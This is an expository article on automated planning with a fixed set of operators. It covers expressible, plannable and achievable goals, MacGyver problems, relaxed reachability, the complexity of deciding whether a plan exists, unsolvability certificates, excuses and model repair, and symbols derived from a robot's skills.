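# Planners with a fixed set of actions: why some goals are out of reach, and what learning new actions changes

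## Three ways a goal can be out of a planner's reach

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to choose a sequence of actions before carrying any of them out. A planner is a program that takes descriptions of the current situation, the goal, and the available actions, including each action's requirements and results. It searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to the goal. Much of today's notation comes from a planner for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, which Nilsson and Fikes described in *STRIPS* (1970).

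A goal can be out of a planner's reach in three ways, each with a different cause and remedy. The planner's vocabulary may be unable to express the goal. The planner may be able to express the goal but find no plan for it. Or the robot's body may be incapable of achieving the goal, whatever the planner does. Because designers normally fix the list of actions before the search starts, it is easy to conflate these limits and claim that a planner cannot formulate goals beyond its actions.

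### A robot, a book and a sofa

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a dissertation on robot planning, gives the example of a robot told to bring a red book from a table to a sofa. To plan this, the robot can ignore nearly everything its cameras record. It needs a few *predicates*, conditions that are either true or false, such as "the book is on the table" or "the robot is holding the book". The *state* is the set of predicates that are true at a given moment.

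An *operator* is the planner's description of an action. Quartey's operator for picking up the book has three preconditions: the book is on the table, the robot is near the book, and its hand is empty. Its effects are to add "holding the book" to the state and to delete "on the table" and "hand empty". In symbols, applying an operator $A$ in state $s$ gives the new state

$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{Del}(A)) \cup \mathrm{Add}(A).$$

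The planner assumes that anything an operator does not mention stays the same. Nilsson and Fikes adopted this convention so that their program would not have to prove, after every move, that the rest of the room had not changed. They also distinguished an operator, which the program uses only while planning, from the corresponding routine, which moves the robot. Most of the confusion about what planners can and cannot do comes from mixing up the two.

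A *goal* is a condition on states, here that the book is on the sofa. A *plan* is a sequence of operators that ends in a state satisfying the goal, where each operator is applicable in the state left by the one before. The plan for the book is to go to the table, pick up the book, go to the sofa, and put the book down. If someone asks for a vase as well, the same operators yield a longer plan with no new programming.

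The *reachable set* contains every state that a sequence of available actions can reach from the starting state. A simplified version of the example has six true-or-false predicates (near the table, near the sofa, book on the table, book on the sofa, holding the book, hand empty) and the four operators of the plan above. The predicates allow $2^6 = 64$ combinations, but only six are reachable, because the robot can be in two places and the book in three.

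Many of the other 58 are impossible, such as those with the book on the table and the sofa at once. But in one of them, the hand is empty and the book is on neither piece of furniture, which describes a book on the floor. The robot could make this happen by opening its gripper while carrying the book across the room. But if a user gives the planner that goal, it will search its six states and find no plan, because no operator has that effect.

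### The level below the operators

The robot carries out its operators by issuing motor commands. Researchers who study how an agent learns what such commands do usually describe the setting as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ taken in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward for each such step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *policy* gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trial and error to raise its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. It can do this without being told $p$. Here $A$ contains the agent's *primitive actions*, the lowest-level commands it can issue, such as a motor command for a robot arm or a move of one cell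 for an agent on a grid.

Nothing in a Markov decision process refers to books or sofas, so the planner's symbols have to be connected to it. *SPOTTER* (Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2020), a system that combines a planner with reinforcement learning, does this with two functions. One maps each low-level state to the predicates that hold in it. The other maps each operator to a control program made of primitive actions, with a rule for where it may start and when it stops (a variant of what reinforcement learning researchers call an option).

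### Not expressible, not plannable, not achievable

**A goal is expressible if the agent can write it in its own vocabulary.** The robot with six predicates cannot be given the goal "the book lies open at page 40", because none of the six refers to pages, even though its gripper might be able to open the book to that page.

Learning new predicates does not automatically solve this problem. In *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a system called UniPred and tested it on tasks that included clearing toys off a table into a box and then wiping the table. UniPred uses demonstrations and a language model's suggestions to invent predicates for intermediate conditions, such as whether a toy is still on the table. But Wang and colleagues assume that someone provides the goal predicates, so UniPred expands the vocabulary for planning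 without expanding the vocabulary for goals.

**A goal is plannable if the agent's current operators yield a plan for it.** The book on the floor is expressible but not plannable. Sarathy and colleagues give a less trivial case, in which an agent on a grid has to open a door but a ball is in the way. The goal is a single predicate, `open(door)`. But the planner's operators act on whole objects ("go to this object", provided that nothing blocks it), and no sequence of them moves the ball aside. The agent's primitive actions, which include turning, stepping forward and picking things up, are enough to do it.

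Sarathy and colleagues call a task *solvable* if some control program over the primitive actions reaches the goal, and *plannable* if some sequence of operators does. They call a task that is solvable but not plannable a "stretch" task, which means the planner lacks an operator it needs to reach the goal.

**A goal is achievable if some sequence of the agent's primitive actions would bring it about, whether or not the agent knows that sequence.** In *MacGyver Problems*, Sarathy and Scheutz (2018) point out that nobody would expect a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to pick up a block, because it has no arms. A programmer could still add a "pick up the block" operator to the Roomba's planner. The goal would then be plannable, but every plan for it would fail when executed. So a plan doesn't show that a goal is achievable unless the operators are accurate, which Sarathy and colleagues assume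 outright for the operators in SPOTTER.

The claim that a planner cannot formulate goals beyond its actions is true, nearly by definition, if "formulate" means "find a plan for". If it means "state", the claim holds only for planners whose designers built the goal vocabulary out of the actions. The book on the floor is a counterexample, and so is STRIPS. Nilsson and Fikes wrote its goals as formulas of first-order logic, such as "there is a box $u$, and $u$ is at place $b$", which refers to no operator. If the claim means that an agent can never bring about what its operators leave out, it is false, as the ball in front of the door shows.

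Research on *goal reasoning*, in which an agent manages its own goals, separates stating a goal from planning for it. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024), a paper on simulated urban search and rescue, describes a cycle in which one step creates goals and another selects which to pursue. If a goal is out of reach for the moment, the agent can postpone it until conditions change.

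### MacGyver problems

The stretch task resembles an earlier one from pure planning. *The MacGyver Test* (Sarathy and Scheutz, 2017) proposes a test of machine resourcefulness to use alongside the Turing test. The name comes from a 1980s television series whose hero gets out of trouble with paper clips and rubber bands. The tester gives an agent a problem it cannot solve with what it knows at the start, and watches what it does. To make this condition precise, the paper defines three nested planning domains, each a triple of states, actions and a transition function that gives the result of each action.

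- The *universe* $\mathbb{U} = (S, A, \gamma)$ covers everything that any agent at all could perceive or do.
- The *world* $\mathbb{W}^t$ is the portion of the universe open to one kind of agent, $t$, with its particular sensors and actuators.
- The *agent subdomain* $\Sigma^t_i$ is the portion of that world that the agent knows at time $i$.

A Roomba can't lift a block, so lifting one is in the universe but outside the Roomba's world. If its wheels allow a manoeuvre but its planner has no operator for it, that manoeuvre is in the Roomba's world but outside its subdomain.

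A *MacGyver problem* is a planning problem in the agent's world whose goal the agent cannot currently reach. It has a starting state $s_0$ and a goal $g$, which is a set of predicates with particular objects filled in. Write $\hat\Gamma_{\mathbb{W}}(s_0)$ for the set of states reachable in the world and $\hat\Gamma_{\Sigma}(s_0)$ for the set reachable with what the agent knows. The condition that Sarathy and Scheutz print is

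$$g \subseteq s' \quad \text{for all } s' \in \hat\Gamma_{\mathbb{W}}(s_0) \setminus \hat\Gamma_{\Sigma}(s_0).$$

The "for all" is awkward. Taken literally, it demands that *every* state in the world but beyond the agent's present reach satisfy the goal, so a single irrelevant state out there would disqualify the problem. If there are no such states, the condition holds trivially and every goal passes. It also fails to exclude a goal that the agent can already reach by known means. The intended condition is surely that some goal state is reachable in the world and none is reachable in the known part:

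$$\exists s' \in \hat\Gamma_{\mathbb{W}}(s_0):\ g \subseteq s' \qquad \text{and} \qquad \forall s' \in \hat\Gamma_{\Sigma}(s_0):\ g \not\subseteq s'.$$

Sarathy and Scheutz use this version in their own proof that a program can in principle recognise MacGyver problems, though the computation needed makes this hopeless in general. In the proof, they search for a solution that exists in the agent's world but not in its initial domain. The 2018 paper repeats the printed formula, but its diagram shows five states beyond one agent's reach, and Sarathy and Scheutz treat each state as a separate possible goal.

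An agent solves a MacGyver problem by *domain extension*, which means adding states, actions or transitions to its subdomain until ordinary planning works. It may get these by observing, experimenting or taking advice. By definition, the additions come from $\mathbb{W}^t$, the world that the agent's body allows, so learning can enlarge the subdomain but cannot take the agent outside that world.

Of the three kinds of unreachable goal, the definition excludes those that the agent's body cannot achieve and includes the other two. It does not require the agent to be able to express $g$. The stretch task is narrower because Sarathy and colleagues assume that the goal is already written in the planner's predicates and that only operators are missing.

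Later surveys have largely kept the 2017 idea. *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2022) restates it as an agent modifying its domain knowledge to reach a currently unreachable goal. *Creative Problem Solving in Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) adds that this definition suits planning well but is less suited to learning systems and to hybrids of planning and learning. That seems fair for the original wording, which includes no rewards or probabilities. SPOTTER's stretch task is one attempt at a definition for hybrids.

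### The block and the towel

Sarathy and Scheutz illustrate the definition with a robot arm, a towel T at location L1, a block B at L2 and an empty location L3. The agent has five operators, and predicates for where an object is, which location the arm is near, and whether the arm is touching or holding an object.

| Operator | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| `reach(o, l)` | o is at l | arm is near l |
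| `grasp(o, l)` | arm is near l; o is at l | arm is touching o |
| `lift(o, l)` | arm is touching o; o is at l | arm is holding o; o is no longer at l; arm is no longer near l |
| `carryTo(o, l)` | arm is holding o | o is at l; arm is no longer holding o |
| `release(o, l)` | arm is touching o; o is at l | arm is no longer touching o; o is at l |

Moving the block from L2 to L3 is a routine sequence of reach, grasp, lift, carry and release. A harder goal is to move it there *without touching it*.

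That request is hard to write as a goal. The goal "B is at L3 and the arm is not touching B" doesn't capture it, because the routine plan also achieves that goal by letting go of the block in its last step. A goal about the final state leaves out what happened on the way. Quartey makes the same point about a robot that has to reach the sofa while avoiding some region of the room, and addresses it with temporal logic, a notation for conditions over a whole sequence of states. In that notation the request becomes $\neg\textit{touching}(B)\ \mathbf{U}\ (\textit{at}(B, L3) \wedge \neg\textit{touching}(B))$, where $\mathbf{U}$ means "until". In the 2018 paper, Sarathy and Scheutz use a simpler method. They use a predicate `touched`, which records whether contact has taken place, and make "touched is false" part of the goal.

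Once the vocabulary includes `touched`, which grasping the block sets, working backwards from the goal shows that no plan exists. Only `carryTo` and `release` can put the block at L3. `release` requires the arm to be touching the block. `carryTo` requires the arm to be holding it, which only `lift` brings about, and `lift` also requires touching. Only `grasp` produces touching, so any plan that gets the block to L3 must include `grasp`, which sets `touched` and makes the goal unreachable.

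The solution is to carry the towel to L2, lay it over the block, and slide both along the surface to L3. To do this, the agent needs a predicate `covered`, which is true when the towel is over the block, and an action `push`, which moves an object along the surface. Its subdomain has neither. Sarathy and Scheutz do not print a full operator for `push`, but one that would work has the preconditions that the arm is touching the towel, the towel and block are both at L2, and the towel covers the block. Its effect is that the towel and block are both at L3. The plan is then to reach, grasp and lift the towel, carry it to L2, push, and release.

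The existing `carryTo` operator has no effect on `covered`, so the planner would never find `push` applicable. The agent must also revise `carryTo` or add a separate operator for covering.

Writing `push` gave the arm no new physical ability. The arm could already slide a towel, and if it could not, the problem would not be a MacGyver problem for that arm.

How much an agent "could already do" depends, though, on how detailed the description of its body is. In the 2018 version, with a cup in place of the towel, the robot has a single pick-and-place operator made up of six smaller actions, including grasp, lift and move over. Sarathy and Scheutz call these the primitive actions and point out that replanning with them fails because grasping the block still counts as touching it. Their sketched solution depends on the agent dropping a precondition and moving the cup sideways without lifting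 it, a new action they call "nudge". If the agent could do only what the six actions and their preconditions allow, it couldn't nudge the cup and the goal would be unachievable, but its motor commands already made the nudge possible.

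## What planning theory proves about a fixed set of actions

Working backwards from the goal showed that the original five operators yield no plan for the block and the towel. The general argument works forwards from the starting state. Let $O$ be the planner's operators and $s_0$ the starting state. The reachable set $R_O(s_0)$ is the smallest set of states that contains $s_0$ and is *closed* under $O$, meaning that applying an operator to any state in the set where its preconditions hold gives a state in the set. We can build this set by starting with $s_0$ alone, applying every applicable operator to the states in the set, adding the results, and repeating until no new state appears. With $n$ predicates there are at most $2^n$ states, so the process ends. A goal is plannable exactly when some state in $R_O(s_0)$ satisfies it.

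### When a new operator helps

Adding an operator never shrinks the set of reachable states, because every plan made of old operators is still a plan. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017) note in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* that the same holds for a single step, where adding operators, or adding states to a set, never reduces the number of successors. But editing an old operator, for instance by adding a precondition to `carryTo`, could make some states unreachable.

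A new operator can easily fail to enlarge the set, though. Write $s[a]$ for the state that results from applying operator $a$ in state $s$. Then $a$ enlarges the reachable set if and only if

$$\exists s \in R_O(s_0):\quad \mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s \quad\text{and}\quad s[a] \notin R_O(s_0).$$

If such an $s$ exists, the agent can reach it with its old operators and then apply $a$, so $s[a]$ is newly reachable. If no such $s$ exists, $R_O(s_0)$, which contains $s_0$, is already closed under $a$ as well as $O$. The new reachable set is the smallest set that contains $s_0$ and is closed under $O$ and $a$, so it cannot be larger than $R_O(s_0)$.

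The robot with the book can reach six states using its four operators. A new operator, "drop the book", requires only that the robot is holding the book, which is true in two of the six. Dropping it adds two reachable states, for a total of eight, because the book can now be on the floor with the robot at either the table or the sofa. An operator "throw the book from the table onto the sofa" can also be used in one of the six states, but it only saves the robot a walk to a state it could already reach. An operator "pick the book up off the floor" can't be used in any of the six, since the book is never on the floor in them.

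Once the robot can drop the book, being able to pick it up off the floor is useful, even though this still makes no new state reachable. It lets the robot hold the book again, and without it a dropped book stays on the floor for good. So the condition tests whether an operator makes new states reachable from $s_0$, but an operator can be useful for other reasons.

An agent may need several new operators to reach its goal. If adding them all enlarges the set of states it can reach, adding at least one of them alone would too. This is because the first step on any path out of the old set starts from a state the agent could already reach, so that step must use a new operator. But this operator alone may not get the agent to its goal, and the agent can't tell from this argument which of the newly reachable states lie on the way there.

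### Ignoring what actions delete

Building the reachable set is difficult because it can be so large. Even 30 predicates allow more than a billion states. Planners therefore often use a faster test, *relaxed reachability*, which assumes that actions never make anything false. In *The FF Planning System*, Hoffmann and Nebel (2011) define the relaxed version of a planning task as the same task with every operator's delete list emptied. Their planner, FF, solves relaxed tasks to estimate how far it is from the goal.

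Without deletions there is no need to keep track of separate states. It is enough to keep one growing collection of facts. Let $F_0$ be the facts true at the start, and in each round add whatever the applicable operators add:

$$F_{i+1} = F_i \cup \bigcup_{A \in O,\ \mathrm{pre}(A) \subseteq F_i} \mathrm{Add}(A).$$

The procedure stops when a round adds nothing. Every earlier round must apply at least one operator for the first time, so the number of rounds cannot much exceed the number of operators. Hoffmann and Nebel use this to prove that a relaxed task can be solved in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the task's size.

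A fact that never enters the collection is unreachable in the real task too. Suppose a real plan passes through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$ Each $s_i$ is contained in $F_i$, by induction. If $s_i \subseteq F_i$, then any operator applicable in $s_i$ has its preconditions in $F_i$, so its added facts are in $F_{i+1}$, and deletions only make the real state smaller. This assumes that preconditions require facts to be true. If an operator requires a fact to be false, the relaxed test counts that requirement as met.

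The test settles the question in the following example. A robot is in a hall next to a locked study, and the key is in a closed box. The goal is to be in the study.

| Operator | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| go to kitchen | in hall | in kitchen | in hall |
| go to hall | in kitchen | in hall | in kitchen |
| take key | in hall; box open; key in box | holding key | key in box |
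| unlock study | in hall; holding key; study locked | study unlocked | study locked |
| enter study | in hall; study unlocked | in study | in hall |

The collection starts with four facts: in hall, box closed, key in box, study locked. In the first round only "go to kitchen" applies, and it adds "in kitchen". In the second round "go to hall" applies too but adds nothing new, so the process stops. "In study" is not among the five facts, which proves that there is no plan.

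"Study unlocked" is left out because "holding key" is left out, and "holding key" is left out because no operator adds "box open". An operator that opens the box from the hall would meet the condition for a useful new operator. One that unlocks the study from the inside would not, because the robot would already have to be in the study to apply it.

Suppose an agent has one coin, which can buy a ticket or a drink, and its goal is to have both. Each purchase requires the coin and deletes it. In the relaxed task the coin is never spent, so the first round adds both "have ticket" and "have drink", and the goal seems reachable. In the real task the agent can only reach three states, in which it has just the coin, just the ticket or just the drink, so it can never have both. The relaxed test can therefore prove that a goal is unreachable, but not that it is reachable.

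Graphplan, an earlier planner that Hoffmann and Nebel built on, detects this case because it also records which pairs of actions and which pairs of facts exclude each other. Each purchase deletes the other's precondition, so the two cannot happen in the same step. Having the ticket also excludes having the coin, so the agent cannot buy the drink a step later either. But checking pairs is not always enough. If the agent has two coins and three things to buy, it can have any two of them, so no pair of them is excluded, even though it cannot have all three. Eriksson and colleagues discuss a family of tests that track combinations of up to $m$ facts. The test with $m = 3$ detects the two-coin case, but adding a third coin and a fourth purchase requires $m = 4$. The amount of computation grows steeply with $m$.

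Fast Downward, a widely used planner, runs the relaxed test before it searches. Users write operators with variables, such as "drive truck $t$ from $x$ to $y$", and the planner has to replace the variables with actual trucks and places. It keeps only the facts and operators that pass the test. If trucks cannot leave their own city, it leaves out operators for loading a truck in another city. If the goal fails the test, it can report at once that the task has no solution.

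The facts a planner discards depend on the operators it has at the time, so an agent that learns has to repeat this step whenever it adds an operator. In the locked-study task, the planner would discard "study unlocked" and "in study", but an operator for opening the box makes both reachable. If the agent doesn't repeat the step after learning that operator, the planner will go on searching a task from which the goal has been removed.

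### How hard it is to tell whether a plan exists

A test for whether a plan exists almost certainly can't be both fast and always right. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete when operators contain no variables. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory bounded by a polynomial in the input size, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and computer scientists assume, without a proof, that no polynomial-time algorithm solves them.

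Bylander's procedure stays within the memory bound by not writing out the plan, since even a shortest plan can run to nearly $2^n$ steps. To find out whether a plan of at most $N$ steps leads from state $A$ to state $B$, it tries every state $C$ as a halfway point and asks the same question about each half, with $N/2$ steps allowed. It checks the halves one after the other, so the second can reuse the memory from the first. The halving goes only about $n$ levels deep, and each level stores just a few states, so the total is around $n^2$ bits. The procedure can still be very slow, because it may try all $2^n$ halfway points at every level.

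Conversely, Bylander showed that any computation that stays within such a memory limit can be expressed as a planning problem. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape. Its run can be turned into a plan by using one operator for each of the machine's rules at each square of the tape. A fast method for planning would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE.

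The problem stays PSPACE-complete even when each operator has at most two preconditions and two effects. It is this hard because operators can delete facts. If operators only add facts, each useful step adds at least one, so the shortest plan is no longer than the list of facts. The problem is then only NP-complete, which means that a solution is quick to check though perhaps slow to find. The remaining difficulty comes from preconditions that require a fact to be false, because adding the wrong fact can then block a later action. If operators have no such preconditions either, the task is the relaxed one, which is easy.

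Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, studied operators with a single precondition and a single effect. Deciding whether a plan exists for such a task is NP-hard (at least as hard as anything in NP), but as of February 2026 nobody knew whether the problem is in NP. It would be if these tasks never needed exponentially long plans, because a short plan is easy to check. Using a program that solves logical formulas, Edelkamp and colleagues found that the most actions any solvable task requires is 29 with five predicates and 39 with six, while the number of states doubles from 32 to 64. This suggests that plans may not become exponentially long, but they did not prove that the pattern continues.

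Planning is harder when operators have variables. In *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995) showed that with variables and a finite number of objects, deciding whether a plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem description. This is because the description is so compact. With 100 objects, one operator with five variables stands for ten billion operators without variables.

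These theorems concern worst cases and rule out a fast method that works on every task. Hoffmann and Nebel observed that almost none of the benchmark tasks used in planning competitions were particularly hard, and that in nearly all of those domains a plan, though not necessarily the shortest, could in principle be found in polynomial time. In practice, when a planner finds no plan after a minute, the agent often can't tell whether it lacks an operator or needs more time.

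### Recognising a MacGyver problem

Sarathy and Scheutz proved that it is also EXPSPACE-complete to decide whether something is a MacGyver problem, meaning one whose goal is reachable in the agent's world but not with what the agent knows. The straightforward half of the proof shows that this decision is in EXPSPACE, because it takes two plan-existence questions, one about the agent's own operators and one about the world's, and each is in EXPSPACE.

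The other half of the proof must show that recognising MacGyver problems is at least as hard as planning. The reduction turns an ordinary planning task into a candidate MacGyver problem. The agent knows exactly the operators of the original task. The world has one extra state, which becomes the new goal, plus "actions and transitions from every state to the new goal state". The candidate should then be a MacGyver problem exactly when the original task has a plan.

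This construction fails as printed. If every state has a transition to the new goal, so does the starting state, and the goal is reachable in the world in one step, whatever the original task was. The agent knows none of the new transitions, so it can never reach the new goal. Every planning task, solvable or not, therefore becomes a MacGyver problem, and the answer gives no information about the original task.

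The repair is to add transitions only from states that satisfy the old goal $g$. In operator form, introduce a new fact `done` and one new operator `finish`:

$$\mathrm{pre}(\texttt{finish}) = g, \qquad \mathrm{Add}(\texttt{finish}) = \{\texttt{done}\}, \qquad \mathrm{Del}(\texttt{finish}) = \emptyset.$$

The new goal is `done`, and the world contains `finish`, which the agent's subdomain lacks. The agent cannot reach `done` because none of its operators adds it. In the world, `done` is reachable if and only if some sequence of the original operators reaches $g$. So the candidate is a MacGyver problem exactly when the original task has a plan, and the theorem holds, provided that the corrected definition replaces the printed one.

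The repaired proof also shows that deciding whether learning a new operator would bring the goal within reach is as hard as planning in general, even when the agent lacks only one operator and we know which one it is. A new operator can help only if its preconditions hold in some reachable state, and finding out whether such a state exists is itself a planning problem.

### Proving that there is no plan

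Anyone can check a plan by going through its steps. A report that no plan exists is harder to trust, since it could result from a bug. Eriksson and colleagues mention that, to prevent guessing, the first planning competition for unsolvable tasks disqualified a planner from a whole group of tasks if it wrongly declared one of them unsolvable.

A certificate that a separate program can check can show that a task has no plan. The certificate is a set of states $S$ that contains the starting state, contains no goal state, and is closed under the operators. No sequence of operators can leave $S$, so no plan can reach the goal. This is the same closure argument as before, but $S$ can be larger than the set of reachable states as long as it still meets these conditions. Every task without a plan has such a certificate, because the set of reachable states itself qualifies.

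Allowing a larger set helps because a short formula can then describe a huge number of states. For the locked study, a certificate is the formula "the box is not open, the robot is not holding the key, the study is not unlocked, and the robot is not in the study". Eriksson and colleagues show that whenever the relaxed test never reaches some goal fact, the facts it never reaches give a certificate of this form. The coin task needs a different formula, "the agent has at most one of the coin, the ticket and the drink". This formula covers the three reachable states and one unreachable state, in which the agent has nothing. No purchase leads out of this set of four states.

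A certificate can also rule out some proposed operators. If a new operator never leads from a state in $S$ to one outside it, the same certificate proves that the goal stays out of reach after the operator is added. For example, an operator for moving the box to the kitchen never leads outside $S$, so adding it would not help. An operator that does lead outside $S$ might help, but the agent may be unable to reach the states in $S$ from which it does so.

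Eriksson and colleagues added certificates to Fast Downward and ran it on 702 unsolvable tasks, with a limit of 30 minutes and 2 GiB of memory per task. They used two heuristics, which estimate the distance to the goal.

| Heuristic | Proved unsolvable without certificates | Proved with certificates | Certificates verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| based on the relaxed task | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| based on merging similar states | 223 | 191 | 155 |

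The verifier had up to four hours per certificate. The paper calls these results encouraging for a first attempt, and they do show that checking is feasible. But the left-hand column shows that on more than two thirds of these tasks, the planner could not prove within half an hour that no plan exists.

Certificates can also be exponentially long for most kinds of planning unless NP equals PSPACE, as Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) note in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*. If every unsolvable task had a short, quickly checkable certificate, a PSPACE-complete problem would be in NP, which few researchers expect. Wang and Abdulaziz extend certification to actions that take time and overlap. They translate the task into timed automata, a model of systems with clocks for which certifying tools already exist. An error in the translation could yield a valid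 certificate for the wrong problem, so they proved the translation correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) covers the related question of whether any plan costs less than some bound $B$. Its certificates use a set of pairs, each containing a state and the cost of reaching it. The set must include the starting state at cost zero, no operator may lead out of it, and every goal state in it must have a cost of at least $B$. This kind of proof would show when a goal is out of reach for an agent with a limited battery, even though a plan for it exists.

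A program may accept a certificate that doesn't help the person who set the task understand why it can't be solved. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) raises this problem and looks instead for waypoints that every plan would have to pass through. For the locked study, those would include having the box open and then holding the key. Most people would accept the explanation that the box would have to be open and can't be.

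### Asking what would have to be different

In *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) define an *excuse* as a small change to a planning task that would make it solvable. For example, a robot that cannot tidy the kitchen might do better to report that it could if the kitchen door were unlocked. The change could be to the goal, the starting state or the operators. They ruled out changing the goal because abandoning it explains nothing. They conceded that a missing operator for unlocking the door may be the better diagnosis, but excluded changes to the operators because there are far more ways to change those than to change the starting state.

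An excuse therefore changes facts about the start or adds objects, but it may not change any fact that directly contributes to the goal. In their main example, a robot in room 0 has to get to room 1. The doors to rooms 1 and 2 are both locked, and each key is behind the other door. They accept only excuses with no superfluous changes, which rules out moving both keys to room 0, since moving one is enough. "If the door to room 1 were unlocked" has no superfluous changes, but it is still unsatisfactory because the robot could unlock the door itself if it had the key. They prefer excuses that no other excuse explains in this way. Among those, they assign a penalty to each change and prefer the excuse with the lowest total.

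One method finds excuses by turning the search into a planning task. It adds artificial operators to the original set that change the starting facts, allows them only before the first ordinary action, and penalizes them so heavily that the planner uses as few as possible. The changes made in this first part of the resulting plan are the excuse. If the number of new objects has a polynomial limit, deciding whether any excuse exists is exactly as hard as deciding whether a plan exists.

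Göbelbecker and colleagues tested this by deleting facts and objects from solvable benchmark tasks. A quick search that does not guarantee an optimal excuse took under five seconds on every damaged delivery task. Storage tasks were much harder, and the search could not solve the two largest within the 30-minute limit. They also built longer versions of the locked-door puzzle, with the doors and keys arranged in a circle. Finding an optimal excuse took about one second with three rooms and almost 20 minutes with twelve. The search ran out of time with thirteen.

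Because the definition of an excuse leaves out operators, it can miss the real reason a goal is out of reach. In the block and towel example, the goal "the block is at L3 and the arm has never touched it" formally has an excuse. If the arm were already touching the block at the start, while `touched` was still false, it could lift the block and carry it to L3 without using `grasp`. But that starting state makes no sense. The goal is out of reach because the `push` action is missing, which a method that can change only the starting state can't identify.

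*Building a connected graph for action reasoning* (Cui and Chen, 2022), a rough preprint, does offer a way to identify missing actions. It sorts planning failures into three causes, each illustrated by an example above. In the locked study, the action that would open the box is missing. With the two locked doors, the right actions exist but the layout blocks them. With the coin, each goal is achievable alone but the two conflict. When ordinary planning fails, the system adds "virtual actions", each with one effect and as few preconditions as possible. If the new plan contains a virtual action that opens the box, the planner has identified the missing action.

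Such a result shows that the planner has no operator for opening the box. Cui and Chen go too far in interpreting it as showing that the robot lacks the ability, since its gripper may be able to lift the lid. Their evidence is also thin, consisting of a handful of worked scenarios with no measured success rates.

*Model repair* changes the operators themselves. Lin, Grastien and Bercher worked on repairing flawed planning models in 2023, and in a 2025 paper with Shome they used counter-example plans, which are sequences of actions that should not work. These plans reduce the enormous number of possible changes that deterred Göbelbecker and colleagues. Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati published a survey of the field in 2025. Two papers from 2026 cite this work. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* covers keeping candidate repairs open while an agent acts, and *LLM-Only PDDL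 Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* uses language models to make the repairs.

In the locked study example, a user might reasonably expect the plan "take key, unlock study, enter study" to work. One small repair is to delete "box open" from the preconditions for taking the key. The planner can then reach the goal, but when the robot carries out the plan, its hand hits the closed lid. The counter-example "taking the key while the box is closed fails" rules out this repair but still allows adding an operator that opens the box. Whether this particular robot can open the box depends on its body, and someone has to let it try the lid to find out.

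## Why some planners cannot even state certain goals

In the locked study and the coin puzzle, a person chose the predicates and used them to write the goal. But if a planner derives its predicates from its own actions, it may have no predicate for a condition that those actions neither produce nor depend on. Nobody can then use the planner's predicates to state a goal about that condition.

### The symbols that a set of skills requires

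In *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2014) asked which symbols a robot needs to plan with skills it already has. They gave a fuller account in *From Skills to Symbols* (2018). They model each skill as an option $o$, a control program with start and stop rules like those in SPOTTER. The option's *initiation set* $I_o$ is the set of states where it may start. A *symbol* is a name for a set of low-level states, together with a test for whether the current state is in the set. For example, "at the table" names every state in which the robot is close enough to the table to count as being there.

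Suppose the robot is somewhere in a set of states $Z$ and wants to be certain that it can carry out option $o_1$ and then option $o_2$. It can check this as follows.

1. Check that $Z \subseteq I_{o_1}$, so that $o_1$ can start wherever in $Z$ the robot is.
2. Compute the *image* of $Z$ under $o_1$, which is the set of all states where the robot might end up: $Z_1 = \mathrm{Im}(Z, o_1) = \{s' : P(s' \mid s, o_1) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in Z\}$.
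3. Check that $Z_1 \subseteq I_{o_2}$.

Longer plans repeat the last two steps. Konidaris and colleagues treat a goal $g$ as one more option that can start only in the goal states and does nothing, so the final check is whether the last image lies inside $g$.

Their theorem is that symbols for the initiation sets, plus a way to compute images, are necessary and sufficient for judging any plan. Sufficiency follows from the procedure above. For necessity, they argue that a plan passes these checks if and only if it is certain to work, so any other correct test must give the same answers. The 2014 paper notes that shortcuts exist in special cases. For example, if every option set switches showing which options could run next, the robot could read the switches. But for any such shortcut, someone could construct an environment where it gives the wrong answer.

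A robot's skills and environment together determine which symbols it needs, so a designer doesn't have to guess them. In principle, the robot can learn the symbols itself by trying out its skills, as one of the researchers' robots later did.

The theorem doesn't guarantee simple symbols. If an option sends every starting state to its own arbitrary end state, the only way to describe its images is to list them. Konidaris and colleagues therefore focus on two kinds of option whose images have short descriptions.

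### Skills that always end in the same place

A *subgoal option* brings the whole state to the same target region wherever it starts. A planner can therefore use the option's *effect set*, the set of all states in which it can end, in place of the image. Many robot controllers come close to being subgoal options, and others do once they are split up. For example, "walk through the door you are facing" can end in different rooms, but splitting it into one option per door makes each option end in the same room every time.

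With $n$ such options, the robot can build a *plan graph*, which has a node for each option and an arrow from $o_i$ to $o_j$ whenever $\mathrm{Effect}(o_i) \subseteq I_{o_j}$. Overlap between the two sets isn't enough, because the robot might finish $o_i$ in a state where $o_j$ can't start. Building the graph takes about $n^2$ comparisons. The robot can then plan by finding a path through the graph, without looking at low-level states.

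This simplicity limits the goals that the robot can plan for. The last check requires the effect set of the final option to lie inside $g$. So unless the goal already holds at the start, **every goal with a guaranteed plan must contain at least one whole effect set.**

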